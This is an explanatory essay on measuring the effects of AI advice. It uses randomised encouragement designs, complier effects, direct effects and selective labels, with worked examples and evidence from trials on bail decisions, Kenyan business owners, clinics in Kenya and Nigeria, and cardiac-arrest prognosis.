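Existing users may also be a poor guide to future ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect the people in the developer's data, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the people in the data make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. For example, early users of a career chatbot might trust it and work harder after an encouraging prediction, while later users grow complacent. The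 predictions would then look most reliable in the developer's records just before they failed. Rodemann and colleagues also prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, so the more a chatbot influences its users' lives, the less its developer may be able to learn from past results about how well it will advise future users.

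## Randomising who receives advice

A developer can't make people follow advice, but she can randomly choose who receives it. If she then compares everyone chosen to receive advice with everyone not chosen, regardless of what they did, the result can't be biased by differences between people who follow advice and people who don't.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, following the advice had no effect. Suppose instead that it helps. A chatbot advises 1,000 randomly chosen users to apply for jobs at other firms, and gives another 1,000 no career advice. In the first group, 560 apply and 580 do well over the next year. In the second, 300 apply and 540 do well.

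The effect of offering advice is the difference between 58% and 54%, or 4 percentage points. It is small partly because the advice changed what only 26% of users did. If advice helps only by getting people to apply, the 40 extra successes must have come from the 260 extra applicants. Applying therefore raised those people's chance of doing well by 40/260, or about 15 points. This is the complier effect:

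complier effect = effect of offering advice / increase in uptake = 0.04 / 0.26 ≈ 0.15

A developer deciding whether the chatbot should give this advice needs the 4-point figure, because most users will ignore the advice or would have applied anyway. The 15-point figure is more useful to a user who is wavering and would apply only if somebody told her to.

### What each figure assumes

The effect of offering advice needs few assumptions. Chance alone must decide who receives the advice, and advising one user must not change another's outcome. The developer must also find out how nearly everyone fared, including people who stopped using the chatbot. The complier effect needs three more assumptions:

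- The advice changes what some people do. If uptake were the same in both groups, the formula would divide by zero.
- The exclusion restriction holds, so the advice affects the outcome only through the action the user takes.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the chatbot recommends. Economists call this monotonicity.

The last assumption can fail because some people dislike being told what to do. Suppose 31% of users apply only if advised to, and applying raises their chance of doing well by 10 points. Another 5% would have applied without the advice but don't because the chatbot told them to, and applying would have lowered their chance by 18 points. Uptake still rises by 26 points. The first group adds 3.1 points to the success rate and the second adds 0.9, so the effect of offering advice is still 4 points, and that figure is correct whether or not the assumption holds. But the formula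 again gives 15, although applying helped the compliers by only 10.

### Who the compliers are

If all the assumptions hold, each group of 1,000 contains three kinds of people. The figures below fit the example.

| | Number of users | Do well without the advice | Do well with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply either way | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Apply only if advised (compliers) | 260 | 146 | 186 |
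| Stay either way | 440 | 154 | 154 |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 580 |

The developer can't tell which users are compliers, because that would require seeing what the same person does both with and without the advice. An advised user who applies may be a complier or someone who would have applied anyway, and an unadvised user who stays may be a complier or someone who would have stayed even with the advice.

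She can still learn what compliers are like on average. Suppose 600 of each 1,000 users are motivated. The 300 unadvised users who apply would have applied either way, and 240 of them (80%) are motivated. The 440 advised users who stay would have stayed either way, and 176 of them (40%) are motivated. That leaves 184 motivated people among the 260 compliers, or 71%. She can use the same subtraction to get the compliers' success rates in the table.

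Comparing followers with non-followers would have misled her. In the advised group, 426 of the 560 people who applied did well (76%), compared with 154 of the 440 who stayed (35%). The difference is 41 percentage points, but applying raised the compliers' chances by only 15 points.

The randomised figures don't measure how much applying helped the 300 people who would have applied anyway, or how much it would have helped the 440 who stayed. Who the compliers are also depends on the advice. A more forceful message might persuade some of the 440, who could gain more from applying than the present compliers or could lose by it. The complier effect might then change even if the job market did not.

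### A risk score shown to a judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of algorithmic advice to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise or set cash bail, which requires a deposit. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a randomly chosen half of cases.

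The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and new criminal activity followed in 25% of them. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It did not significantly improve the judge's decisions by any of the study's measures. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

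The arrested person did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, so it could affect that person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, unless the judge mentioned it in court. The same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so seeing it in one case might have influenced the judge's decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted the analysis to first arrests to reduce this risk.

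### How to measure a change in errors when some errors are invisible

The judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by setting bail for someone who would not have committed one if released. Only the first kind of error appears in the records (this is the selective labels problem again), so nobody can calculate the judge's total error rate, with or without the recommendation.

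The trial can nevertheless measure the difference between the two error rates. Suppose each half of the trial had 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

| | Judge alone | Judge shown the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a crime | 140 | 130 |
| Released, committed no crime | 560 | 550 |
| Bail set | 300 | 320 |

Let H be the number of people in each half who would commit no crime if released. H is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. The judge alone released 560 of these people, so the other H − 560 faced bail needlessly. With the recommendation, the judge released 550, so H − 550 faced bail needlessly, which is 10 more. The recommendation also led to 10 fewer releases that ended in a crime, so the total number of errors did not change, whatever H is.

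In symbols, let p01 be the share of all cases in which the person would commit no crime if released but the judge sets bail, and p00 the share in which such a person is free on a promise. Let p10 be the share in which the judge releases someone who then commits a crime. Since p01 + p00 is the same in both halves, any rise in p01 is an equal fall in p00:

change in p01 = −(change in p00)

The change in total errors is therefore the change in p10 minus the change in p00, and the records show both. Anyone who thinks one kind of error is worse can weight the second term. Ben-Michael and colleagues count only what people would do if released, so their measure ignores any effect of bail itself on later crime.

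### An algorithm that never decided alone

The same reasoning isn't enough to grade the algorithm as a replacement for the judge, because the algorithm didn't decide cases in any group of the trial. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the algorithm recommends bail for 200 people whom the judge releases. Of these, 50 commit a crime and 150 do not. Following the algorithm would have avoided 50 errors and caused 150, a net increase of 100.

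In another 100 cases, the algorithm recommends release and the judge sets bail. Nobody knows what these people would have done if released. Following the algorithm would cause 100 more errors if all of them would have committed crimes, and would prevent 100 if none would have. Overall, the algorithm would make between 0 and 200 more errors than the judge, so it is no better than the judge in this example.

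Randomisation can narrow such a range. One type of defendant might face bail more often when the judge sees the recommendation and go free more often when the judge doesn't, so each half of the trial fills in some outcomes missing from the other. In the real data, the bounds showed that the algorithm alone would set needless bail more often than the judge did. The evidence favoured the judge for anyone who considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a crime. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 favoured the algorithm. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same information.

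### Random predictions as a test for performative effects

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, randomise the prediction itself. Their test assigns each person one of two predictions by a coin flip, then checks whether the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the prediction has a performative effect. The test needs no trained model, so a developer could run it before building one.

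They also derive a formula for the number of people needed in each group. If a and b are the shares with a good outcome in the two groups, and the test uses the usual 5% threshold for significance, then:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For shares of 54% and 58%, the top bracket is 0.9856 and the bottom one is 0.0032, so N is about 1,180. The formula works for any two shares, so it also applies to the trial of career advice. Because the difference between the shares is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

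A trial of size N would miss the effect about half the time, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the estimated minimum for detecting it. At that size, a difference as large as expected would only just reach the threshold for detection, and chance makes the observed difference smaller than expected about as often as larger. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which takes about twice as many people.

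| Outcomes in the two groups | N per group from the formula | Per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 190 | 390 |
| 54% and 58% | 1,180 | 2,400 |
| 54% and 55% | 19,000 | 38,900 |

The first row matches the earlier example of jobseekers who heard different predictions. The career advice trial, with 1,000 people in each group, was too small. Its 95% interval for the effect of offering advice runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. Dividing by the 0.26 rise in uptake gives an interval of roughly −1 to 32 points for the complier effect. In the bail trial, uptake rose by only 0.056, so the same division would multiply any error by about 18.

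Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where a given number of people is too few to distinguish the effects of two predictions. In their simulations, ten people per group were enough to detect drastic differences, while 10,000 per group were too few to detect very small ones.

The simple version of the test assumes that the prediction affects everyone equally. If an encouraging forecast raised half of users' chances by 10 percentage points and lowered the other half's by 10, the two randomised groups would have the same average outcome and the test would show no effect. A developer who suspects this can test each kind of user separately if she has enough of each.

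### The ethics of random advice

Withholding advice at random is easier to defend than giving people random predictions. If a chatbot gives a well-qualified jobseeker a randomly chosen prediction that her chance is 30%, it deceives her, and she may not apply. In medicine, a random prediction that a patient will die could lead doctors to stop trying to cure someone they could have saved. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such testing can be ethically doubtful in health care, and offer their formula partly to minimise the number of people exposed. But a trial that is too small is also hard to justify, because it exposes people to the risk and probably won't produce a clear result.

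A developer can avoid deceiving users by randomising only whether they see the chatbot's honest forecast. This measures the effect of seeing that forecast, but not the effect of a different one. She could also randomise between two recommendations when the chatbot rates them about equally. No user then receives advice that she believes is worse, but she learns only about cases where the ratings are close.

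Randomising who receives sincere advice can also be a problem, because some people may miss out on good advice or receive bad advice. In the field experiment with Kenyan business owners, the AI assistant harmed owners whose businesses were already weak. Otis, Clarke and colleagues defend the experiment in the study's online appendix, arguing that nobody knew beforehand which group would do better, and that participants had agreed to take part and could easily stop using the assistant. They consider it more ethical to test such a tool on a few hundred people than to risk denying millions a useful tool or encouraging them to use a harmful one.

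This argument is strong for a first trial but weakens as evidence accumulates, so a company that tests advice continuously needs a rule for when to stop. Participants' freedom to quit also protects them only partly, because an owner whose profits are falling may not realise that the advice is the cause.

Researchers can remove the risk to patients by keeping the advice from affecting treatment. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after seeing a language model's comments. A physician then examined the patient independently and decided the treatment. Because treatment didn't depend on the model's comments, the study couldn't measure whether they would have made patients healthier.

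### What the control group should receive

A trial measures the effect of offering advice relative to whatever the control group receives. If that group receives nothing, the trial counts every benefit of the conversation, including any benefit of sitting down to think about the problem. If it receives a good leaflet, the trial measures what the chatbot adds to the leaflet.

In an early draft of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) say they gave their control group a business guide because any help might prompt owners to think about their business, and they wanted to know what the AI added beyond that. Owners also reported their own revenue and profit, and giving both groups something should make any wish to please the researchers similar in each. Earlier studies suggested that owners rarely read such guides, so the guide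 was close to a placebo. The trial of GPT-4o in the UK used conversations about hobbies for a similar purpose.

Most control groups can get advice elsewhere. About a third of the Kenyan owners used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment began in 2023, and the share would presumably be higher now. A trial today would therefore often compare one chatbot with another. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to launch a product, but it can't show whether AI advice is better than none.

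In the bail trial, the algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so the researchers could tell how often the judge would have agreed anyway. A chatbot's developer could likewise generate advice for users in the control group, store it without showing it to them, and later ask what they did. She needs this record to calculate the increase in uptake, and therefore the complier effect.

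### When the AI gives no advice

A chatbot that declines to advise would be a convenient but possibly misleading control condition, because people who know that an AI has declined may not behave like people who have no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. Each clinician treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

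The results below are for the conditions on which the model's prediction was withheld or would have been.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. In an exploratory comparison, failures to give needed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness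 or practice might explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones.

A trial that used this message as its control condition would compare the model's advice with something worse than no AI. If clinicians missed as many needed treatments with the model's predictions as with the message, the trial would find no difference, even though both groups missed more than they would have with no AI.

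Declining to advise on one question can also affect how people treat later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* withheld advice from some participants on two of eight tasks, but gave all 455 participants advice on the last two financial decisions. Among participants who rated themselves highly on financial skill, 53% of those who had earlier gone without advice accepted it on these decisions, compared with 38% of those the AI had advised every time. Among the other participants, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how either system compares with people deciding alone.

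Randomly withholding advice on some of a user's questions may change how the user responds to advice on the others. Randomising by user instead of by question avoids this problem but requires more users. As a compromise, the developer could keep the control group unaware that the chatbot could have advised them, but this raises ethical objections to secrecy.

### Field trials with business owners and clinicians

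Few trials of language-model advice have measured real outcomes. In the Kenyan experiment, 322 business owners received access to an assistant on WhatsApp and 318 received the guide. About 15% of the owners with access never asked the assistant a business question, and the others typically asked roughly one a week. In an early draft, Otis and colleagues estimated the average effect on an index of revenue and profit at 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The interval excludes large average gains but includes an effect about as big as that of conventional business training.

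Otis and colleagues report that owners in the two groups were equally likely to say they had made changes to their business. If "acting" means making any change, the assistant did not increase uptake, so nobody could calculate a complier effect.

Randomising access supports the finding that access harmed weaker owners, but it does not establish why. The early draft suggested that they did worse because they asked about harder problems, while the published version attributes the difference to which pieces of advice owners carried out. Nobody randomised what owners asked or which suggestions they chose, so selection could distort the comparisons behind either explanation.

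Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, has tested language-model advice on more patients. Its system, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and marks possible problems in green, yellow or red. An early version reached only about 60% of visits, and the current one runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

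Those figures come from reviews of what clinicians did, and a later trial measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as an unplanned hospital visit or a return with the same symptoms.

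Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The adjusted result is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

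The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, too few to reliably detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. By the formula above, an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall would take about 10,800 patients per group. Patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results, which raises the number to about 16,000 if the trial's own allowance for this is right.

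Clinicians also followed only some of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. So it's plausible that patients would have benefited more if clinicians had followed more of the advice, but the trial can't confirm this because clinicians chose which alerts to follow.

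The odds that experts rated the treatment plan as appropriate were 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the AI. The Nigerian study found a similar contrast. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans that health workers had revised with the model's help, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. A developer who graded the advice from the notes would therefore have judged it more favourably than one who asked the physicians who had examined the patients. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the examining physician's.

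| Study | Uptake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenyan business owners | About 85% asked a business question; no increase in the share making changes | No clear average effect on revenue and profit |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenyan clinicians | Followed 19.5% of red alerts fully and 57.3% partly | Treatment failure 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
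| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigerian health workers | Followed about a third of recommendations | Little or no improvement according to physicians who saw the patients; no patient outcomes |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, US judge | Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 points | No significant change in errors |

None of these studies found a clear average benefit, but that doesn't show the advice was useless. When advice changes only some decisions, a sizeable benefit in those cases looks small in the average. The language-model studies also used systems from 2023 to 2025, which today's models far surpass. But better advice might not lead to better outcomes if people kept following it as selectively as the Nigerian health workers did.

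### Advice that people adapt

The complier effect treats advice as either followed or not, but more than half of the responses to Penda's red alerts were partial. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how people use advice that they neither fully follow nor ignore. They asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat difficult cases described in writing. For each patient, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs. An expert panel had already rated every combination.

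Physicians chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3% of the time after seeing a single recommended treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different dose, and these were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further from the recommendation. Some physicians wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient.

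The complier formula would be badly misleading here. The recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing exactly the recommended treatment by 18.8 points, from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the share of good decisions by 9.2 points. Dividing 9.2 by 18.8 suggests that following the recommendation improves a physician's chance of a good decision by 49 points. Yet if every physician had followed it every time, the share of good decisions would have fallen by 15 points. The formula counts improvements that physicians made by changing the recommended treatment, or by looking at the case again, as effects of the treatment itself.

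## When users choose what to follow and the advice also changes the outcome

Developers can randomise who receives advice to deal with users following only some of it, and make a separate forecast for each action to deal with the advice changing the outcome. But either remedy can fail when both problems are present.

In the randomised example, advice raised applications by 26 percentage points and the success rate by 4. Dividing 4 by 26 gave a complier effect of about 15 points, assuming the advice helped only by getting people to apply. If 2 of the 4 points came instead from the advice reassuring users or raising their expectations, then only the other 2 came from the extra applications, and applying raised the compliers' chances by 2/26, or about 8 points.

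The exclusion restriction fails in this case, and the calculation needs an extra term:

effect of offering advice = direct effect + (increase in uptake × complier effect)

The direct effect is the average change that the advice causes other than through the user's action. The trial measures the effect of offering advice and the increase in uptake, but these give only one equation with two unknowns, the direct effect and the effect of the action.

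| Direct effect (points) | Left for the extra applications (points) | Complier effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 23 |
| 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows fit the trial's results. The direct effect could well be negative, since advice can worry people. In the UK trial of GPT-4o, well-being dropped right after the conversations about personal problems, before anyone could have followed the advice. Each point of direct effect shifts the estimate by almost 4 points here, and by more when the advice changes fewer people's actions.

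The advice may also change how much applying helps. Suppose encouragement makes people more confident at interviews, which produces 20 extra successes among the 560 advised users who apply. Applying then raises a complier's chance of success by about 8 points without encouragement and 11 points with it. The usual formula gives 15, which is too high in both cases.

When users choose whether to follow advice, separate forecasts for following and not following it can look wrong even if both are right on average across all users. Suppose the earlier forecasts, a 40% chance of losing a job without retraining and a 10% chance with it, are right in this sense. Half the users are motivated, with a risk of 25% if they do nothing and 5% if they retrain. For the other half, the risks are 55% and 15%. If 80% of the motivated users and 20% of the others retrain, 7% of those who retrain lose their jobs,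 compared with 49% of those who don't. The 40% forecast then looks too low and the 10% forecast too high, and retraining seems to cut the risk by 42 percentage points instead of 30.

### Separating the two routes

One way to detect a direct effect is to look at people whose actions the advice couldn't have changed. For example, users whose visas tie them to their employers can't act on advice to apply elsewhere, so any effect it has on them is direct. That effect may differ from the direct effect on other users, though, because the advice might frustrate someone who can't leave.

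Researchers had similar doubts about a trial of letters encouraging flu vaccination, since a letter might, for example, also prompt people to take other precautions. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues analysed the trial in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (2000). *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) reanalysed it, using recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to be a complier. It found no sign of a direct effect on people who would have gone unvaccinated with or without a letter, and weak evidence of one on people who would have been vaccinated either way. The letter lowered compliers' chance of a flu-related hospital visit by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant.

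A developer could instead record who applied and try to divide the effect of the advice between the two routes. This requires assuming that applying was as good as random among users with the same advice and recorded characteristics, which ignores unrecorded reasons why some users applied and others didn't. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, notes that this assumption is untestable. Without it, when the action and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the developer can't even tell from the data whether the effect through the action is positive or negative.

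Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) propose stronger designs in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms (with discussions)*. One of them adds a second, separately randomised push towards the action. In the career example, this could be practical help with filling in application forms, with results like these:

| | Apply | Do well |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advice nor help | 30% | 54% |
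| Help only | 56% | 56% |
| Advice only | 56% | 58% |

The help raises the application rate by 26 points and, through those extra applications, the success rate by 2 points, so applying raises a person's chance of success by about 8 points. The advice raises the application rate by the same amount but the success rate by 4 points, so the other 2 points are its direct effect. A fourth group that received both the help and the advice would show whether applying does more for people who have also heard the advice.

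This works only if the help affects success solely by getting people to apply, which would not be true if a better-written form also made employers more likely to hire the applicant. The help and the advice must also persuade similar people, or at least people who gain equally from applying. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes a version with six groups, in which people with and without the treatment are encouraged to act, discouraged from acting, or left alone. This version provides information only about people who respond to the encouragement.

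In a crossover design, each person experiences both conditions. A chatbot might advise a user to go for a walk and record whether she does. Later, the researchers would arrange for her to walk exactly as much without the advice, so any difference in her mood would be due to the advice itself. According to Imai, this assumes that the first stage doesn't affect the second and that arranging the action doesn't itself change the outcome. Neither assumption is plausible for career advice, since a user can't forget being told that she is a strong candidate.

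Applying for jobs also changes people's confidence, which is a further problem if the developer wants to know how much of the effect comes from confidence. Díaz (2022) shows that a trial may still be able to separate the effect through confidence from the rest if advice never makes anyone less likely to act. Díaz argues that this assumption may be reasonable in trials that randomise encouragement.

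The 4-point effect of offering advice remains correct however the advice affects the outcome. It measures the effect of the whole message, including its tone and any forecast, so two chatbots that recommend the same action could get different grades because one is more encouraging. It doesn't measure how much a user would gain by applying without talking to the chatbot.

*Mind the Gap* describes the exclusion restriction as typically mild for encouragements, but not suited to every setting. A reminder to book a medical appointment probably has little direct effect on the outcome, while a long conversation about someone's career prospects is much more likely to affect the outcome directly.

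### Forecasts that lead doctors to withdraw life support

Both problems occur together when doctors predict whether patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest will wake up. If the doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

Doctors and families tend to continue treatment for patients with better prospects, so the known outcomes come from an unrepresentative group, which is called the selective labels problem. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that doctors also get feedback on only one kind of error. If they wrongly predict recovery and continue treatment, the patient's poor outcome reveals the mistake. But if they withdraw treatment because they wrongly predict that she won't recover, her death seems to confirm the prediction that helped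 cause it. The mistake is hidden in the same way when a chatbot wrongly talks a user out of applying for a job.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients at one US hospital. 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a known poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included deaths from organ failure or another arrest in this group because doctors might have held back some treatments. If none of the 1,431 could have recovered, the recovery rate with full treatment would be 26%; if all of them could have, it would be 86%. The researchers consider this range too wide to be useful.

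### Asking experts about the missing outcomes

They therefore asked 38 experts from several countries to judge what would have happened. The experts reviewed cases by video in groups of three or four and could ask questions about each patient. Each then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven categories ranging from "no chance" to "more than 50%". The reviews took 1,032 hours of the experts' time.

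In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had a chance of 1% or more, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment. All the experts thought so in only 15.9% of cases, and they disagreed in 47.9%.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these judgements to evaluate prediction models in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Of the 2,497 patients in their data, 1,068 had known outcomes, and each of the other 1,429 had estimates from three to five experts. They graded the models separately on the two groups, using the AUC and mean squared error for known outcomes and the average gap between a model's prediction and the experts' mean estimate for missing ones.

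| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Gap from experts, missing outcomes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 |
| Neural network, moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 |
| Neural network, strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 |
| Decision trees, known outcomes plus expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 |

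The models have nearly the same AUC, so a developer could not tell them apart by AUC alone. The network trained only on known outcomes predicted far better outcomes than the experts did for patients whose outcomes were missing. The network whose predictions were closest to the experts' did badly on the known outcomes, with a squared error of 0.407. Predicting a 50% chance for every patient would have given an error of 0.25.

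Shen and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between accuracy on known outcomes and agreement with experts on missing ones. The conflict may be less severe than it appears from the neural networks' results. The third network's training also counted each known poor outcome 32 times, which lowers its predictions for everyone. The decision-tree model came much closer to the experts than the first network did, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

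Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a prognosis is right. These experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistakes, so they may share the pessimism that the study was meant to examine. Elmer and colleagues tested them by including 30 patients who had recovered, without telling them. The experts' median estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was above 50%, and nobody put it at 25% or lower. This shows that the experts can recognise patients who are likely to recover, but not that they can tell a 0% chance from a 5% chance in someone much sicker.

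Averaging the estimates may also hide real disagreement about how to judge a patient's prospects. Shen and colleagues' main analysis converts most categories to their upper limit, so an estimate of "more than 5% and up to 10%" becomes 10%.

The method used to fill in missing outcomes can greatly affect individual patients. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained models on data from 2,676 patients using ten methods, six of which used expert estimates. All ten models had an AUC of about 0.92 on patients with known outcomes. But for 323 of the 1,650 patients with missing outcomes (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. If doctors had withdrawn treatment whenever the predicted chance was 1% or less, they would have done so for 0.6% of these 1,650 patients using one model and 52%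 using another.

Inverse-propensity weighting was one of the ten methods, but its assumptions fail here. Doctors almost never continue treatment for some kinds of patient, so there is no overlap. Their decisions also depend on things missing from the data, such as what the family tells them.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Patients who stay on life support despite a poor forecast provide more direct evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. It excluded anyone whose life support was withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 patients had a good outcome.

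Missing eye reflexes are a standard sign of a poor outlook. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had this sign, but in the second week only 1 of 33 did. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs in the second week had a good outcome. Waiting seems to make the forecasts more reliable, but doctors make most decisions to withdraw life support between about days 3 and 10.

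Sixteen patients are too few to rule out rare recoveries. If 10% of such patients could recover, a group of 16 would include no recoveries about 19% of the time. Doctors and families also saw the test results, which may have influenced later care. The researchers compared the 101 patients with 39 they had excluded because treatment was withdrawn early. The excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued treatment, which suggests that few of them would have recovered.

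Withdrawing life support can distort randomised trials too. Suppose a new treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, but in each group doctors withdraw life support from a tenth of the patients who would have recovered. The recorded recovery rates are then 45% and 54%, so the benefit looks like 9 points instead of 10.

If doctors know who received the treatment and believe in it, they may also persist longer with those patients. Suppose the treatment is useless and 50% of patients in each group would recover if kept on life support, but doctors withdraw it from 8% of these potential survivors in the treated group and 10% in the other. The recorded recovery rates are then 46% and 45%, so the treatment seems to help slightly. The doctors' expectations affect the result, just as reassurance did in the career example.

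*Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Taran, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17 of 69 brain injury trials in leading journals reported how often doctors withdrew life support. In the paper's simulations, withdrawing it from patients who could have recovered changed whether a result was statistically significant in a median of 22% of trials. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the simulated trials were designed to detect a real effect only 80% of the time.

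### When good advice is only half followed

A doctor who stops treatment makes one decisive choice. A chatbot's advice often has several steps, and a plan that works well if the user completes it may leave her worse off if she stops halfway. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet represent what a person does as a mixture of two policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation:

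actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

θ is the probability that she follows the recommendation at each step.

Suppose a user earns £40,000. A chatbot recommends that she leave her job to take a course, then apply to firms across the country. Left to her habits, she would stay in her job, and if she did take the course, she would apply only to local firms. The table shows what happens if she has a 50% chance of following each recommendation.

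| What she does | Probability | Later pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in her job | 50% | £40,000 |
| Takes the course, applies nationally | 25% | £50,000 |
| Takes the course, applies locally | 25% | £20,000 |

Her average pay is £37,500, which is £2,500 less than without advice. For any θ, her average pay in thousands of pounds is 40 − 20θ + 30θ², which exceeds 40 only when θ is above two thirds. When θ is lower than that, the chatbot should advise her to stay in her job, although the best decision is to take the course and apply nationally.

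A developer who graded each step separately could also draw the wrong conclusion from the outcomes. Users who take the course earn £35,000 on average, compared with £40,000 for those who stay, so recommending the course looks like a mistake. But it would have been good advice if everyone who took the course had also followed the next recommendation.

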